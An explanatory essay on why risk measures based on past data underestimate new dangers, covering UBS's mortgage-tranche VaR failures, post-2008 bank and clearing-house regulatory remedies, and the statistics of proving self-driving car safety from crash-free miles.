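When a security is too new to have the price history that VaR requires, the bank's staff use another security's history instead, a step called mapping. According to Jorion, UBS mapped its AAA mortgage tranches to AAA corporate bonds. Its VaR for the tranches therefore reflected how the prices of very safe companies' debt had moved.

Hedging made the positions look even smaller. *Subprime Crisis* describes protection that covered only the first 2 to 4 percent of losses on some of the tranches. UBS based these amounts on analyses of past price movements, according to its April 2008 report to shareholders, which the financial journalist Felix Salmon quotes in his post *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds*. The analyses had indicated that such protection would cover any loss, so the trading desk considered the positions fully hedged. Write-downs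 on the full $50 billion came to about 43 percent, more than ten times the 4 percent at the top of the protected range.

Senior managers saw only net figures, which left out any position the bank considered fully hedged. A $1 billion tranche with $20 million to $40 million of protection could therefore count as zero. Staff regarded the super senior tranches as "VaR neutral", meaning that buying more would not raise VaR. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that this was why the tranches did not appear in key risk reports.

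The executive board relied mainly on stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose in a specified bad scenario. These could have revealed what VaR missed, but UBS built them from historical statistics too. Its staff had discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the actual shocks were far larger than any in the tests.

The low readings also encouraged UBS to buy more. The tranches required little capital, and the bank's high credit rating let the desk finance them cheaply. They earned so little per dollar that the desk needed large holdings to make a worthwhile profit. It kept the super senior tranches of the CDOs it put together and, according to Salmon's extracts, bought another $20.8 billion of super senior tranches from others. Some competitors had begun to cut back in the third quarter of 2006, but UBS was still adding to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007, when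 managers considered asking for higher risk limits.

UBS was cautious about some risks. It repeatedly turned down its investment bank's requests for higher risk limits and for approval of loans to heavily indebted companies. After large losses on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, it strictly preferred securities it expected to be able to sell quickly. This preference favored the mortgage securities that would do the most damage.

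The usual check on VaR, which counts the days when losses exceed it, gave no warning at UBS either. Jorion counts no such days in 2006 or the first half of 2007, then 16 in the third quarter and 13 in the fourth. An accurate VaR would have produced two or three a year. Goldman Sachs did get an early warning this way. In December 2006 its managers noticed that losses on its mortgage desk had exceeded VaR for several days in a row, and after investigating, they reduced the bank's risk. This check can reveal an unfamiliar danger, but only once the danger has started to cause losses in the daily results.

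### What a longer history could have shown

*UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a news article on the shareholder report, says that the bank's VaR and stress tests drew on five years of "relatively positive growth". A longer lookback window would have added little relevant data. More years of corporate bond data would still have covered the wrong asset, and the tranches themselves had little earlier history. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, according to Coval and colleagues. By value, CDOs built from other structured securities rose from 2.6 percent of all securitizations in 1998 to 55 percent in 2006. A window of ten or fifteen years would have contained no nationwide housing crash, and for most of that time few such CDOs existed.

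Fresher data would not have revealed the mortgage risk either. Even if UBS had updated its corporate bond prices every morning in the spring of 2007, it would still have calculated its VaR as if the mortgage tranches were safe company debt.

The best argument for a longer window concerns house prices. Löffler (2008), in *Caught in the Housing Crash*, asked what a risk manager could have forecast in mid-2005 with a standard model:

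this quarter's price change = a + ρ × last quarter's change + a random shock

Here a and ρ are constants fitted to past data, and ρ measures how strongly price changes persist. Löffler simulated 100,000 possible paths for US house prices up to the third quarter of 2008. With data starting in 1987, even the worst 0.1 percent of outcomes showed little more than a pause in growth. With data starting in 1975 and adjusted for inflation, the worst 1 percent ended at least 2 percent below the level prices actually reached. Banks normally claim to prepare for even less likely events, so Löffler blames risk managers who did not use their tools properly, or bank managers who overruled them.

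This is good evidence that people could have imagined the housing crash. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the longer window, because Löffler also switched to a different house price index. A forecast of house prices would have helped UBS only if its staff had then worked out how falling prices would affect the tranches. UBS skipped that step by mapping the tranches to corporate bonds.

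Others in the market could estimate, at least roughly, how falling house prices would affect mortgage securities. Coval and colleagues quote an investor's account of a call in March 2007 with Fitch, one of the agencies that rated these securities. Fitch's staff said that their model assumed rising house prices and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 percent for an extended period. They added that with a 2 percent decline, the damage might reach the AA or AAA tranches. Löffler cites research on analysts' reports from before the crash, which found that analysts who considered falling house prices mostly estimated the resulting losses correctly but thought such a fall very unlikely. People can therefore use a long record of an underlying cause, such as house prices, to anticipate the risks of a new product, provided that they identify the cause and take its bad years seriously.

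### A limit that needs no estimate of risk

In its report for the first quarter of 2008, UBS stopped including its US mortgage positions, some of its most dangerous holdings, in VaR. The bank wrote that VaR was neither an adequate measure of the risks in such hard-to-sell positions "nor an appropriate risk control tool". According to *5,500 jobs to go at UBS as losses continue*, the change cut the bank's reported 10-day VaR by more than half, from 665 million to 306 million Swiss francs.

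A bank can limit how much of a product it holds even if it cannot estimate the product's risk. If UBS had capped its super senior tranches at $10 billion, the same 43 percent write-down would have cost it about $4.3 billion instead of $21.7 billion. Declining to buy tranches from others would have saved about $9 billion, if those tranches lost as much as the average. Neither limit would have required forecasting house prices or defaults, but the cap would have had to apply to the full face value, because many of the positions counted as zero after hedges.

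UBS had no such ceiling for most of its business lines. It had no hard limit on its total balance sheet until mid-2007, though senior managers had discussed one since 2005. In March 2007 a risk committee rejected a request for hard limits for the time being. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission thinks a different approval process might have led to a ceiling on face value. UBS approved its partly hedged trades one at a time, after it held the tranches. Given their volume, it should have reviewed them as a new line of business. *UBS admits Sfr20.9 billion loss for 2008* quotes the bank's conclusion that "our balance sheet was too large".

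Caps have weaknesses too. A cap on total assets treats a dollar of government bonds like a dollar of CDOs, so it encourages a bank to hold riskier assets that pay more. A separate cap for each product avoids this, but only if the bank recognizes that the products differ, and UBS had classed its tranches with corporate bonds. Managers can also raise a cap when business is good. UBS's mortgage and CDO teams both asked for higher risk limits in 2007, while the bank's analysts were warning about subprime. A cap would probably have reduced the losses, but only if managers had kept to it while the business still looked safe and profitable.

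### A chain of errors

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission attributed the losses to a chain of poor strategic decisions, missed follow-ups and too little skepticism about the bank's own systems, not to VaR alone or any other single factor. It found that the bank's overall failure to assess and limit its mortgage risk had broken Swiss banking rules, but it called the lack of a balance sheet limit a legitimate business judgment.

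Almost half the write-downs came from outside the super senior tranches. Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment unit that UBS set up and then closed in May 2007, accounted for about 22 percent of the total. Senior managers spent much of their time reabsorbing it. Another unit had put part of the bank's emergency cash reserves into AAA securities, assuming it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price.

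The bank already had some of the missing knowledge. After the losses at Dillon Read, internal auditors told the risk committee that losses could suddenly wipe out the lower tranches of a CDO, leaving the AAA tranches unprotected. The investigators found no sign that anyone followed this up. The committee did order a search for similar risks in the investment bank, but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

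The bank's research analysts had been publishing evidence that the subprime market was getting worse, including a presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?", but they did not expect the AAA tranches to suffer. If managers had ignored VaR and listened to the analysts, they might have cut back on subprime mortgages in general, but they would have had no specific reason to sell the super senior tranches.

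Part of this account comes from UBS's own report to the regulator. The bank's legal and internal audit departments prepared that report, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. Internal audit had not warned about subprime securities in its own reviews of the investment bank. But the regulator made its own inquiries and confirmed the bank's main conclusions. It found no evidence that risk staff had recognized the danger and ignored it.

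For AI, the case raises the question of what anyone can learn from a clean record about an ability that earlier systems lacked.

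## How bank regulators tried to correct the measure

After 2008, regulators wanted to stop required capital from shrinking in quiet years. Some of their remedies keep a past crisis in the calculation permanently. Others raise requirements when lending grows unusually fast, or limit a bank's borrowing regardless of its estimated risk. Most of them faced their first severe test in the market turmoil of March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

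### Keeping a crisis in the data

In 2009 the Basel Committee proposed adding a second VaR to its capital rule. To compute stressed VaR, a bank applies the price changes of a very bad year, such as 2008, to its present positions, however long ago that year was. Youngman describes how the bank then multiplies the result by three and adds it to the existing charge:

required capital = 3 × current VaR + 3 × stressed VaR

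Suppose a bank's 10-day VaR is $30 million in a quiet market and its stressed VaR is $90 million. The old rule required $90 million of capital, and the new one requires $360 million. If current VaR halves, the requirement now falls by 12.5 percent instead of 50 percent. But if a new crisis triples current VaR, the bank needs another $180 million under either rule. Youngman's main reservation is that although stressed VaR keeps capital from falling too far in calm markets, the other components of the requirement are as procyclical as before.

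This became a practical problem in March 2020, when extreme price moves raised current VaR and caused a burst of exceedances at many banks. The multiple of three is a minimum, and a bank with five or more exceedances in the past 250 trading days has to use a higher one, which reaches four at ten exceedances. In the example, if current VaR tripled and the bank had ten exceedances, required capital would double from $360 million to $720 million.

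Supervisors limited the rule's effect. The European Central Bank temporarily lowered the part of the multiple that it sets. In June 2020 the European Union changed its law to let supervisors disregard exceedances not caused by faults in a bank's model. These steps were probably sensible, but the penalty for exceedances is itself a trailing measure, because it raises capital requirements after losses have occurred.

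Stressed VaR also does nothing about a risk that the bank has left out of its model or mapped to the wrong asset, as UBS did. To address this separately, the 2009 proposals would require banks to include every relevant price in their models unless a supervisor allowed an omission, and to hold capital against defaults and downgrades over a full year, at a 99.9 percent confidence level. Regulators did not trust the banks' default models for securitized products, so they applied charges from the rules for ordinary lending. Youngman thinks the default charge should also discourage banks from moving loans into their trading accounts to reduce required capital, a practice that seems to have been an important source of procyclicality.

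### Averaging the worst losses

Like any VaR, stressed VaR does not reflect the size of losses beyond it. In 2012 the Basel Committee proposed replacing VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. The Committee's reason, quoted in *Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (Herdegen, Khan and Munari, 2024), was that VaR could not capture "tail risk", the risk of rare but very large losses.

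The final rules average the worst 2.5 percent of outcomes, which is roughly the 19 largest losses in a window of 750 trading days. A new loss of $100 million would raise the average by about $5 million, and a new loss of $1 billion would raise it by about $52 million.

Herdegen and colleagues prove that expected shortfall can still miss enormous losses. Suppose a position earns $1 million with a probability of 99.9 percent and loses $10 million otherwise. The worst 2.5 percent of outcomes consist of 0.1 percent losses and 2.4 percent gains, and their average is a gain of $560,000. By this measure, the position needs no capital. A position a thousand times as large could lose $10 billion, but its average is still a gain, so it needs no capital either. The problem does not arise if a position has no gains to offset its losses. But the super senior tranches resembled the example, since they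 paid a small, steady income until they lost a great deal.

Like stressed VaR, the new measure uses data from a crisis, which raises the question of what to do with prices that have no record from that time. The rules scale up the result for the prices that do have one:

expected shortfall = stress-period figure for the prices with a long history × (current figure for all prices ÷ current figure for the prices with a long history)

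The ratio cannot be less than 1. If the stress-period figure is $60 million and the two current figures are $22 million and $20 million, the result is $66 million. The bank in effect assumes that its newer risks would grow in a crisis by the same factor as its older ones, so a new product with a stable price today adds very little. To limit this weakness, the rules impose a separate stress charge on prices based on too few actual trades, and they bar banks from using their own models for securitizations.

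Adoption of the new market risk rules has been slow. Canada, Japan and Switzerland had applied them by early 2025, but by mid-2025 the European Union had postponed them twice, to January 2027. More than a decade after the Committee proposed to replace VaR, many large banks were still using it to set their capital.

### Margin at clearing houses

A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and pays if one of them defaults. It collects initial margin, a deposit against future losses, and usually sets the amount with a measure much like VaR. It also collects variation margin, which each side pays on days it loses money. Margin can rise much faster than required capital because a clearing house can demand more cash within hours.

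Since 2013 the European Union has required clearing houses to use at least one of three tools against procyclical margin. A clearing house can add a buffer of at least 25 percent in normal times and use it up when margins rise, give a weight of at least 25 percent to data from stressed periods, or set a margin floor based on volatility over the past ten years. The *Consultation paper on review of EMIR RTS on APC margin measures* (2022), from the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, reviews all three.

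In the table's invented example, a clearing house's model produces a margin of $100 million in calm markets and $200 million in turbulent ones. The margin would be $300 million if calculated from stressed data alone and $140 million if calculated from ten years of data.

| Tool | Margin in calm markets | Margin in turbulence | Extra cash demanded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $100 million | $200 million | $100 million |
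| 25 percent buffer | $125 million | $200 million | $75 million |
| 25 percent weight on stressed data | $150 million | $225 million | $75 million |
| Ten-year floor | $140 million | $200 million | $60 million |

Each tool reduces the sudden demand by collecting more beforehand. How much it helps depends on details that ESMA was still trying to settle in 2022, such as when a clearing house may use up its buffer, which data count as stressed, and how the ten-year window should include stressed periods. By March 2020, a window of exactly ten years no longer contained the 2008 crisis.

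*Review of margining practices* (2022), by three international groups of regulators (the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO), gives the most detailed account of what happened that month. Daily variation margin calls by clearing houses rose from around $25 billion to a peak of $140 billion. This increase came directly from price changes, so a better risk measure would not have prevented it. Required initial margin rose by about $300 billion over the month, mostly because of volatility and the models' reactions to it, and less because of changes in trading volumes and positions.

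For the many trades that do not go through a clearing house, the two sides often calculate initial margin with a standard industry model. The model's requirements for a given portfolio stayed fairly stable, although volatility in key underlying markets was similar to that in cleared markets. The review attributes this stability to the model's conservative design. This is good evidence that large jumps in initial margin are partly a design choice, though a stable requirement may prove too low if turbulence lasts.

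The margin system did its main job, since there was no widespread concern that traders would default. More than half of the clients surveyed saw no significant increase in their need for cash, but some needed much more than they had expected. Clients mostly avoided selling assets at distressed prices, which the review partly credits to central banks' support for the markets. March 2020 therefore does not show what the same margin calls would have done without that support.

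PostTrade 360 reports that ESMA found EU clearing houses had applied the three tools inconsistently. ESMA's *Review of RTS No 153/2013 with respect to procyclicality of CCP margin* (2023) proposed more detailed rules for the tools. Since then, much of the effort has gone into making margin calls easier to predict. In January 2025 the three international groups published final reports on margin, which Regulation Tomorrow describes as an attempt to improve transparency and help non-bank market participants prepare for calls. According to a RegAlert summary, ESMA completed rules in March 2026 that require clearing houses to disclose how their models work and offer tools for simulating future margin. Predictability lets traders set cash aside before a large call, even if it doesn't make the call smaller.

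### A buffer that follows lending

A national authority adds the countercyclical capital buffer to banks' capital requirements when lending across the country's economy seems to be growing dangerously fast. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) explains how to calculate a starting point for the buffer's size.

1. The authority divides all debt owed by households and non-financial companies by GDP and expresses the result as a percentage.
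2. It subtracts the long-term trend of that percentage. The difference is the credit-to-GDP gap.
3. It converts the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets. The buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5 percent from a gap of 10 points. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

If debt is 156 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25 percent. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need another $1.25 billion of capital.

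The Committee's main aim is for banks to have enough capital to keep lending after a boom ends. If the buffer also slows the boom, the Committee considers that a side benefit. Authorities announce increases up to 12 months ahead to give banks time to raise the capital, but cuts take effect at once.

The Committee chose credit after comparing several warning signs. House and share prices rose before crises but fell back long before banks got into trouble, so an authority that followed them would have released the buffer too early. Bank profits were a good signal in a few cases, such as the United States and Britain before 2008, and a poor one elsewhere. Credit spreads, the extra interest that companies pay on their bonds, worked well before 2008, but they would have made the US recession of 2001 look worse than the troubles around 1990.

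Bank losses were a poor signal for building the buffer, which bears on any attempt to judge risk from a lack of incidents. Losses are low in every good year, whether the boom is modest or extreme, so they cannot show how much risk has built up. An authority that raised the buffer whenever losses were absent would require very high capital early in an expansion, perhaps years before banks needed it.

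The credit gap can also mislead. In *The Unreliability of Credit-to-GDP Ratio Gaps in Real Time* (2011), the economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found that later revisions to the US gap were as large as the gap itself. Most of the revision came from the trend, which is the estimate of what was normal at the time. That estimate changes as a few more years of data arrive, and a gap that looked alarming may vanish.

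One reply is that an authority never has the later data anyway. The Committee estimates the trend at each date using only the data available up to then, and this version of the gap often gave useful warnings before past crises. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, a defense from the Bank for International Settlements, concedes that many criticisms have merit but finds that the gap is a robust single indicator across many countries and crises. But a signal with a good average record can still mislead a particular country for years.

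The gap can also widen in a recession simply because GDP has shrunk. To correct for this, the Bundesbank's *Guide for the countercyclical capital buffer in Germany* keeps the previous quarter's figure if inflation-adjusted GDP is lower than a year earlier.

The Basel Committee's *Countercyclical capital buffers* (2026), the current version of the guidance, keeps the gap as a common reference point but leaves the decision to each authority's judgment. That judgment is hard in good times, when banks are profitable and the cost of more capital is easier to see than the benefit. *The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) argues that the buffer and similar tools remain underdeveloped, and that regulators still rely mostly on larger versions of the rules they had before 2008.

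When the pandemic arrived, several authorities had a buffer to release. Britain cut its buffer rate from 1 percent to zero on March 11, 2020, and canceled an increase to 2 percent due in December. Sweden cut its rate from 2.5 percent to zero. The United States had never raised its buffer above zero, so it had nothing to cut. Even a perfect credit indicator would not have helped, because the pandemic had nothing to do with a lending boom.

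Some authorities have responded by keeping the buffer above zero in normal times. Britain treats 2 percent as its standard rate, and Spain introduced a rate of 0.5 percent in October 2025. The 2026 guidance permits this approach but does not require it. According to the guidance, a releasable buffer may work better than an ordinary one of the same size because banks may be reluctant to let their capital fall below a regulatory threshold in a crisis, but more willing to lend if the authority lowers the threshold. With a buffer already in place, the authority has to recognize a crisis when it comes, which is much easier than predicting one.

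### Spain's automatic provisions

Spain had tried an automatic version of the same idea since 2000. A provision is money that a bank sets aside from its profits to cover bad loans. Banks normally make provisions once loans go bad, so they set aside very little in a boom. Spain's dynamic provisions added a fund that grew when current losses were low:

amount added to the fund = a × growth in loans + (b × total loans − provisions for known bad loans)

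Here a is a rate for losses hidden in new loans, and b is the average rate of provisions for bad loans over a full lending cycle. Suppose a is 1.5 percent and b is 0.5 percent. In a boom year, a bank's loans grow by €10 billion to €100 billion, and it sets aside €50 million for bad loans. It has to put €600 million into the fund. In a later year, its loans shrink by €4 billion to €100 billion, and its provisions for bad loans reach €1.5 billion. The formula now gives −€1.06 billion, so the bank can take €1.06 billion out of the fund to cover its losses.

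Low losses therefore led to more protection instead of less, without anyone having to decide that a boom was under way. The formula set a floor and a ceiling for the fund, but officials changed both. Estrada and Saurina, in *Spanish Boom-Bust and Macroprudential Policy*, explain that new accounting standards lowered the ceiling in 2005. The fund then stopped growing relative to loans in the last years of the boom.

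The best evidence on the results comes from *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply* (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2017). A preprint (Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues, 2012) describes the design. Because the formula affected banks differently depending on what kinds of loans they had, the researchers could compare how much different banks lent to the same firm at the same time. They used Spain's credit register, which covers nearly every business loan. This comparison separates the effect of the rule from changes in how much firms wanted to borrow.

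After the rule began in 2000, banks cut their lending to a given firm by more if they had to set aside more. But firms soon found other lenders, and within three quarters the rule had no discernible effect on their total credit. The cuts were smaller for firms with little capital, so Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2013) suggest in a later draft that tighter requirements may shift lending toward riskier borrowers.

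In the crisis, when firms could not easily switch banks, the funds made a large difference. According to the published study, each additional percentage point of buffer was associated with 9 percentage points more credit to firms, 6 points more employment and a 1-point higher firm survival rate. Fernández de Lis and Garcia-Herrero (2012), in *Dynamic provisioning*, likewise conclude that Spain's system worked more as a buffer than as a brake on lending.

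The Spanish fund did not stop the boom. Private debt, excluding the debts of financial firms, rose from 103 percent of GDP at the beginning of 1999 to 206 percent at the end of 2007. Estrada and Saurina report that the average share of bad loans at Spanish banks then rose from 0.6 percent in 2006 to 4.9 percent in 2009 and 14 percent in 2013. The fund peaked at 1.5 percent of credit risk-weighted assets, which was not enough for some banks. Officials had set its size using the recession of 1993, the worst in 30 years until then, when GDP fell by a little over 1 percent. In 2009 GDP fell by 3.6 percent. Even a full countercyclical buffer of 2.5 percent would have been only two-thirds larger than the Spanish fund.

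### Stress tests and the leverage ratio

Stress tests became a regular part of bank supervision after 2008. A supervisor describes a severe recession, estimates each bank's losses, and can require more capital if too little would remain. Scenario designers can make the test countercyclical by assuming a larger shock when the economy is doing better. Under the Federal Reserve's policy, the severe scenario normally raises unemployment by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if needed to reach 10 percent. If unemployment starts at 4 percent, it has to rise by 6 points, but if it starts at 7 percent, a rise of 3 points is enough.

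Unlike a lookback window, a stress test can include events that have never occurred, but only if someone thinks of them. Kress and Zhang add that the usual tests assess each bank largely on its own and leave out how one bank's reaction can hurt the others, for example when banks sell the same assets at once. Such tests therefore miss much of the feedback that makes a crisis worse.

In 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress-test results over two years and publishing its models and scenarios for comment in advance. Both changes would make capital requirements more predictable. Averaging would also make the requirements slower to respond to new risks, and banks that know the models can adjust their holdings to reduce the losses the models project.

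The Basel leverage ratio limits borrowing without estimating risk. It requires a bank's capital to be at least 3 percent of its total exposure, which is roughly its assets plus certain commitments. This limits leverage to about 33, however calm markets are. A bank that increased its leverage from 20 to 25 because VaR had fallen would still be within the limit, so the rule prevents only the most extreme borrowing. Like any cap on total assets, it also gives banks a reason to prefer riskier ones. Youngman suggests adding simple limits on particular positions.

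The ratio can also become a constraint at the wrong time. In spring 2020 banks took in large deposits and held more government bonds and central bank reserves, which increased their total exposure. The Federal Reserve left the bonds and reserves out of the calculation for large banks until March 2021. In November 2025 US regulators permanently reduced the additional leverage requirement for the largest banks, effective April 2026.

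### A VaR that rises in booms

In *Market BuVaR*, Wong (2011) proposed correcting the risk measure itself. Bubble VaR is a form of expected shortfall that enlarges past price falls during a boom, and past price rises during a bust, by a factor Wong calls the bubble.

For example, if the bubble factor is 2, a past one-day fall of 3 percent counts as 6 percent. The calculated loss for an investor who owns $100 million of shares rises from $3 million to $6 million, while the figures for someone who has bet against the shares do not change. Ordinary VaR would typically fall for both as the market grew calmer. Wong's measure makes joining a boom more expensive than betting against it, which is the incentive a regulator would want.

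The factor is difficult to choose. Someone has to judge whether high prices are a bubble or a lasting gain in value, which is at least as hard as judging whether a country has borrowed too much. Wong argues that the measure rises ahead of crashes. The measure is still a proposal, so nobody knows how banks would respond to it or how often it would give a false alarm.

### Accuracy and gaming

Like a longer lookback window, most of these remedies have the drawback of making a measure less responsive to current conditions. A longer window suits a regulator better than a trader who needs a good forecast for tomorrow.

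Regulators have partly avoided this conflict by using different measures for different purposes. The new market risk rules base capital requirements on expected shortfall in a stressed period, but supervisors still test banks' models by comparing daily results with current VaR. Losses in normal times should almost never exceed a measure designed for a crisis, so few exceedances would be weak evidence that the measure is right.

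Changing the data does not solve the problem that some banks want a low figure. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng found that banks had more exceedances in the quarter after their capital fell, which suggests that they had understated their risk when capital was most valuable to them. The effect was strongest when the financial system was under stress. However, O'Brien and Szerszen's five banks reported VaR that was too high before the crisis, so banks do not always understate their risk. The Basel Committee's main answer is a floor. Once the rule is fully in force, the risk-weighted assets that a bank calculates with its own models cannot be less than 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give.

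### What each remedy depends on

| Remedy | What it needs in order to work |
| --- | --- |
| Stressed VaR and expected shortfall | A past crisis that affected the risks banks hold today |
| Margin buffers and floors | Traders who can afford larger deposits in quiet times, and stressed data that stay in the window |
| Countercyclical buffer based on the credit gap | An indicator that rises with the danger, and an authority willing to act up to a year ahead |
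| Countercyclical buffer above zero in normal times | An authority that recognizes a crisis and releases the buffer quickly |
| Dynamic provisions | A record of losses that includes a recession as bad as the next one |
| Stress tests | People who can imagine the right disaster, and supervisors who act on the results |
| Leverage ratio | A complete count of assets and commitments |
| Bubble VaR | A way to tell a bubble from a lasting rise in value |

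Data from a past crisis are the easiest of these to obtain, but they offer little protection against a new kind of loss. An indicator of build-up can give a warning before any losses occur, but only if someone has correctly identified what is building up. The leverage ratio and the permanent buffer require the least foresight, but banks pay for both in safe years as well as dangerous ones, so they always have a reason to ask regulators for lower requirements.

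## Self-driving cars and what miles without a crash can prove

Self-driving cars offer the strongest case among AI systems for judging safety by past events. Their operators know how far the cars have driven, US regulators require crash reports, and human drivers provide a standard of comparison. By the end of June 2026, robotaxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is far enough to learn a lot about the rate of injuries, but still not much about the rate of deaths.

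### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small chance p of a fatal crash in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next. The chance that it completes n miles without a fatal crash is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run is very unlikely. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which the run would have had less than a 5 percent chance. The largest value left is the 95 percent upper bound:

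(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

By the rule of three, a system that completes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000. A system with a higher rate would have such a clean record less than 5 percent of the time. This does not mean there is a 95 percent probability that the rate is below 3 in 1,000.

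*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

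Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles it would take to measure the rate precisely, or to show a modest improvement on human drivers.

| What the miles should show, with 95 percent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate no worse than that of human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
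| Rate lower than that of human drivers, if it is truly 20 percent lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

RAND's *Driving to Safety* concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe enough by test-driving them before release. Waymo has since driven the distances RAND calculated were needed to demonstrate safety on injuries and crashes, but largely while carrying passengers. Much of the evidence therefore came after the decision to release the cars, when ideally it would have informed that decision.

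The human rate changes too. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives 1.20 for 2024.

### Why a clean record needs other evidence

The problem is older than self-driving cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered software that must almost never fail, such as aircraft controls with a permitted rate of one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They asked how long a program will keep working if it has already run for T hours without failing. For an observer with no other knowledge of the program, the answer is

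chance of no failure in the next t hours = T ÷ (T + t)

A program that has run without failure so far has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. To have an even chance of a billion hours without failure, engineers would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years.

The formula is even more discouraging when use is growing. For a 95 percent chance of no failure, the next stretch can be only one-nineteenth as long as the record. A company whose cars had driven 19 million miles without a death could be 95 percent confident of avoiding one for only the next million miles. If its fleet then drove 19 million miles in a year, its chance of a year without a death would be one in two. One response is to start with a few cars and add more as the record grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing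 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes earlier work that calculates how much driving a given record can support at each stage.

An observer usually has other knowledge about a program, such as how its developers worked, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this knowledge has to be very strong to make up for limited testing. Someone who can test a program for only a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, must essentially believe this before the test begins. A developer's past successes do not justify that much confidence. After ten successful projects in a row, and with no other information, the chance that the next one succeeds is 11 in 12. Even that figure assumes the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how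 similar two pieces of software are.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini considered their basic message still valid, but they objected to readers who took it to set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate. Faster computers, for example, had made very long simulated tests practical, although confidence then depends more on whether the simulation is right.

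Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much prior evidence helps with cars. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, does not require an assessor to put a probability on every possible failure rate. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the cars meet some engineering target ε. The method then finds the least favorable set of beliefs consistent with that statement. For a record without failures, the distance needed for 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below p works out as

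miles needed = ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (p − ε)

The table takes p as RAND's human death rate and ε as a hundredth of it.

| Prior confidence that the cars are at least 100 times as safe as human drivers | Miles without a death needed |
| --- | --- |
| 10 percent | 476 million |
| 50 percent | 273 million |
| 80 percent | 144 million |
| 90 percent | 69 million |

Good evidence gathered before road testing can therefore cut the required test distance by three-quarters, while a skeptic needs more miles than RAND calculated. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such evidence could come from simulation and from a separate safety system, for instance one that only stops the car. Such a system might be simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods.

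A single death would more than undo the advantage of prior confidence. At 90 percent prior confidence, it would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion if the assessor allows that the cars might be almost perfect, as in one of the paper's examples. A death would be so surprising with nearly perfect cars that it would count heavily against the belief that the cars meet the target.

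### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crash rates next to a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, based on police reports and traffic data. The benchmark leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human figure to allow for the 32 percent that people don't report to the police. The comparison includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault.

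| Type of crash, through June 2026 | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95 percent |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82 percent |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82 percent |

The top row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. Although 3 is a small count, chance alone could not plausibly explain a gap this large. Even with a generous allowance for luck, the true reduction is probably at least 85 percent.

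The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 predicted, but 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against 169 predicted.

The results have been steady as the fleet has grown. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* cites a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles that found an 85 percent reduction in serious injuries. Waymo reported a 92 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent at 220 million. The reduction in all injury crashes was 82 percent in each of the last three updates.

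These are running totals, however, which have the longest possible lookback window, so each update mostly repeats the miles in the one before. If the injury crash rate had doubled in the second quarter of 2026, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82 percent to about 79 percent. Waymo also publishes its individual crash records, so outside researchers can check shorter periods, though their estimates will be noisier.

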